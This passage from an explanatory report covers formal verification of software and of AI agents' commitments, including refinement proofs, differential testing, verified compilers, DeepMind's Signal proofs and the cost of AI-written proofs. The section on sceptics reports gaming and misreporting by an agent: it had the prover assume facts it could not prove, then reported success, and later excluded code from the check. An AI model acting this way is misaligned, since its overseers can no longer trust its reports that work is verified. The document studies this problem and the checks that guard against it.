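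Missing requirements also affect professional security software. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had language-model agents write and verify 78,000 lines of such software, including an implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. An agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys, and every proof still passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The program completed its opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and the fault appeared only when it received the first encrypted packet.

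An agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. The seller's owner should therefore test the seller against buyers that other people wrote.

### From specification to model

A model may satisfy a formula only because it leaves out the runs that would violate it. If an engineer forgets that the channel can lose notices, the four-state model has no loop at s1, and the seller's commitment seems to need no fairness assumption.

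Two quick tests catch some of these omissions. The first is to check that the model can reach every situation of interest, for example that EF(paid ∧ ¬notice received) is true and that the model can stay there for more than one step. The second is to break the model on purpose. If the engineer replaces delivery in s2 with a loop, so that the seller keeps the money without delivering, the check should fail. If it still passes, the formula does not test what the engineer thinks it does.

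Neither test helps with an event that nobody considered, such as an airline's bankruptcy. To find such events, the engineer needs records of past bookings or advice from people who know the trade.

### From model to code

A language model's specification of an existing program may not match that program. Tolmach and Klaus report that the SysMoBench team asked Claude to specify the part of the database etcd that keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little in common with etcd's code. Specifications written by leading language models scored near 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

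A refinement proof establishes that the code does only what the model allows. The engineer writes a rule that assigns a model state to every state of the code, and then proves two things:

- The code starts in a state that corresponds to an initial state of the model.
- Every step of the code corresponds to a step of the model or leaves the model state unchanged.

Every run of the code then corresponds to a run of the model, so whatever never happens in the model never happens in the code.

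For the data seller, a half-sent file could correspond to s2, where the payment notice has arrived but the data have not. If the seller's computer crashes after receiving the notice but before saving it, the seller restarts with no record of the payment, so its state corresponds to s1. The model has no step from s2 back to s1, so the proof fails. The engineer must either make the seller save each notice before acknowledging it or add the crash to the model.

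Promises that something eventually happens need a further argument, because the code might stay in s2 forever. The engineer could prove that the number of bytes left to send keeps falling until it reaches zero, but that proof fails if the transfer can stall.

Refinement proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Tolmach and Klaus cite the operating-system kernel seL4, whose 8,700 lines of C took years of expert work to verify. Tools can now do part of the work automatically, by using fixed rules to translate a program into a prover's language. Proving that the code matches the specification still takes effort because, as Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains, production code is full of bit manipulations and hardware-specific shortcuts, and rarely looks like the clean algorithm in the standard.

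Differential testing, a substitute that takes less work, runs the model and the code on the same inputs and reports any difference. Amazon uses it for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. *signal shot pre launch* lists Cedar among the systems that engineers have verified in Lean. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) describes two versions of the software: a readable model, about which the team proved theorems, and fast Rust code that customers use. The team sends random policies and access requests to both versions and checks that the answers agree. The team found 4 bugs through the proofs and 21 more through differential testing and other random tests.

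As with trials of a language model, agreement on random inputs bounds the failure rate only for inputs of that kind. It doesn't rule out a fault that appears only for one particular order number, which a dishonest programmer could easily plant.

### Deriving the code from the protocol

An engineer can avoid part of the gap by letting the agreed protocol control the agent's messages directly. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) does this with an adapter, a general-purpose program between an agent and the network. In its purchase protocol, a buyer requests a quote, the seller names a price, and the buyer either buys or rejects.

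The adapter works out which messages the agent may send, based on what the agent has sent and received so far. It presents them as forms with blanks, such as an offer with an empty space for the price. The agent's own code chooses one or more forms and fills them in. The adapter then checks all the completed messages together before sending any. If a buyer tries to accept and reject the same quote, the adapter sends neither message.

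Christie and colleagues prove that agents built this way can send only messages the protocol allows and can carry out every course of events it allows. The agents can work over a network that loses messages or delivers them out of order, because an agent can safely resend a message that the other side has already received.

However, the adapter, like the Airlock, cannot make an idle seller deliver, so verifying AG(paid → AF delivered) still requires a separate check of the seller's policy.

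In *Strabo*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) applied a related method to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard for shopping by AI agents. The standard consists of data formats, prose and examples. Writing its checkout procedure as a formal protocol exposed an unstated assumption that the shopper's agent waits for a reply before it sends its next request. An agent that doesn't wait might reduce its order from ten files to one and immediately confirm the purchase. If the confirmation arrives before the reduction, the merchant sells it all ten files.

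Their version replaces changes to an order with a cancellation and a new order. Agents built from it worked with Google's sample merchant through a program that translates the messages, so firms could adopt the method one agent at a time. A sample merchant is much simpler than a real shop, though. The formal protocol also lets a shopper confirm and cancel at the same moment, and the server's setup determines which one counts.

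### From source code to compiled code

Most proofs about software concern the source code, but a computer runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. Philipp notes that a compiler bug could invalidate any of his guarantees. One remedy is a compiler with its own proof of correctness, such as CompCert for C. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents helped port CompCert to Lean in six weeks.

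Smart contracts, programs that hold and pay out money on a blockchain, have similar tools. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* proves that one compiler preserves the behaviour of every program, apart from details such as running costs. The compiler's input is an intermediate language, but most smart contract programmers write in Solidity. A verified translation from Solidity to that language does not exist, partly because Solidity has no official mathematical definition on which to base a proof.

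Google DeepMind avoided the compiler problem by proving theorems directly about the machine instructions. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They show, among other things, that a stolen key does not expose earlier messages and that security returns after a temporary break-in. These were the first proofs to link such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

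Language models helped draft the security goals in Lean. Human experts reviewed every goal, according to DeepMind's announcement, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). A formal description of the processor defined what each machine instruction does. Agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean's proof checker accepted. (The summary of the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure of over three million.) The result depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, roughly one for every 250 lines of proof.

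EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the DeepMind team also deliberately restored two old bugs in the software and proved that each violated a security theorem. This is good evidence that the theorems are not trivially true.

The proofs covered a small test program linked with libsignal, not the Signal app. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists what the proofs left out: group chats, the phone apps, key generation, use on several devices, and leaks through timing or power consumption. The proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic operations are secure.

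### Where verified systems have failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems whose builders had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

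The proofs had therefore worked, and the faults were outside what they covered. One fault let a client insert extra commands into a request, because unverified code encoded the messages incorrectly. An agent's verified policy would be just as exposed if an unverified program read the payment notices.

More recent faults have appeared inside the verified part. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in libcrux, a verified cryptographic library. Two were in the mathematical specification of an encryption standard, and one was in a proof that the documentation described as complete. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the library's developers, who had written that nobody had found a bug in the verified code.

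### From code to world

Even correct code can act on false information. Suppose the travel agency and its customer use a smart contract that holds the customer's payment. The contract refunds the customer if the airline cancels the flight, and otherwise pays the agency after landing. A blockchain has no direct access to flight information, so the contract relies on an outside data feed, which may be wrong.

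Because of a date mix-up, the feed wrongly reports that the customer's flight was cancelled. The customer flies to Lisbon, and the contract refunds the fare anyway. Every instruction runs exactly as the engineer verified. The parties wanted AG(cancelled → AF refunded) and no refund otherwise, but the code can only implement a rule about what the feed reports. A compiler can do little about this. Paradigm's proof, for example, holds for any outside world whose responses are deterministic, even if they are consistently false.

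The contract could instead follow the majority of three feeds. If each is independently wrong 1% of the time, at least two are wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if all three copy the same airline database, they are all wrong together 1% of the time. The parties could also allow a week for objections before any money moves, which gives a person time to correct the record but delays every correct payment.

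### Whether cheap proofs make verification routine

In autumn 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, reported that he had asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. According to Tolmach and Klaus, a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the order of events). Some readers concluded that verification now takes only a prompt, while others doubted that anyone knew what the proofs were about.

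The result showed that the toolkit had real bugs and that formalising it was a low-effort way to find them, but not that the repaired toolkit is correct. The language model had written its own interpretation of the code, and Tolmach and Klaus argue that proofs about this interpretation do not automatically apply to the program.

Optimists can point to a steep fall in the cost of proofs:

- Philipp needed about six hours of supervision for one encryption scheme, while a junior developer took about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. He estimates a saving of 20 to 40 times, though from this single comparison.
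- *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the cost at a few dollars per line of code. Its agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines.
- *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) verified two libraries without changing the code that runs, although for one of them the proof leaves out the faster versions for particular processors.

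At a few dollars per line, a program the size of seL4 would cost tens of thousands of dollars to verify, though a kernel is probably harder to verify per line than cryptographic code. The optimists' best argument is that a proof checker's result does not depend on who wrote the proof. People need to read only the specification and the other trusted definitions, which in the Signal project were 0.4% as long as the proofs. Language models can also draft specifications and look for flaws in them.

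Sceptics argue that making proofs easier to produce has moved the difficulty to the specification and the model, where no proof checker can help. An agent that gets credit for finished proofs may also find it easier to weaken the statement than to repair the code. One of Philipp's agents told the prover to assume the facts it could not prove, then reported success. After he banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the check. Tolmach and Klaus add that language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the errors in one set of machine-written specifications. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in human work remaining valuable. Matsakis objects that nobody will pay for a proof that costs more than the mistake it prevents.

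The sceptics are right that the difficulty now lies in getting the specification right, and DeepMind's own project supports them, since experts reviewed every security goal. But this is less of an obstacle for commitments than for software in general. The specification for a sale of data is a few formulas long, and thousands of firms could use the same one. Experts could reasonably spend months on such a template, and checking each new seller against it could then become routine. Two agents that negotiate an unusual deal in an afternoon have no such template. A proof about their deal might expose mistakes, but it would give little assurance that the deal was what their owners wanted.

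### Updating a verified agent

A proof applies to one version of a program. The Signal proofs cover version 0.105.4 of libsignal, and a later version needs new proofs. The work an update requires depends on which layer changes.

| What changes | What the engineer has to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| The compiler | The proofs about compiled code |
| The seller's code | The refinement proof or differential tests, and the proofs about compiled code |
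| The behaviour of the bank or the data feed | The model, the check against the specification, and any proof that uses the model |
| The terms of the promise | Everything |

Many old proofs will still work after a small change, and agents can try to repair the rest. The engineer has to prevent the agents from changing the specification while they do this. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* uses automatic checks that reject edits to protected files and confirm that each proof obligation was met rather than removed.

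Changes in the outside world are easier to miss, because no file in the project changes when a bank alters its refund rules. Matsakis proposes that agents record the evidence behind each judgement that no machine can prove. An automatic test then fails whenever any of that evidence changes, which forces the agent to reconsider the judgement. The engineer could save a copy of the bank's rules as part of the evidence and update it regularly. The test doesn't assess the agent's reasoning, which other agents can review later.

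An update can also break promises that are already in force. Suppose the owner replaces the seller's program while 40 buyers have paid and are waiting for data. A check of the new program normally starts in s0, where nobody has paid, so it can pass even if the new program ignores the old orders. The engineer should also start the check from every state in which the old program might stop, after converting the old program's records to the new format. The converted records must list every paid but undelivered order as owed.

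The terms may also change. If the old program promised delivery within three days and the new one promises it within five, the 40 waiting buyers are still entitled to delivery within three days. The new program has to keep both promises until it has served those buyers or they have released it from the old one.
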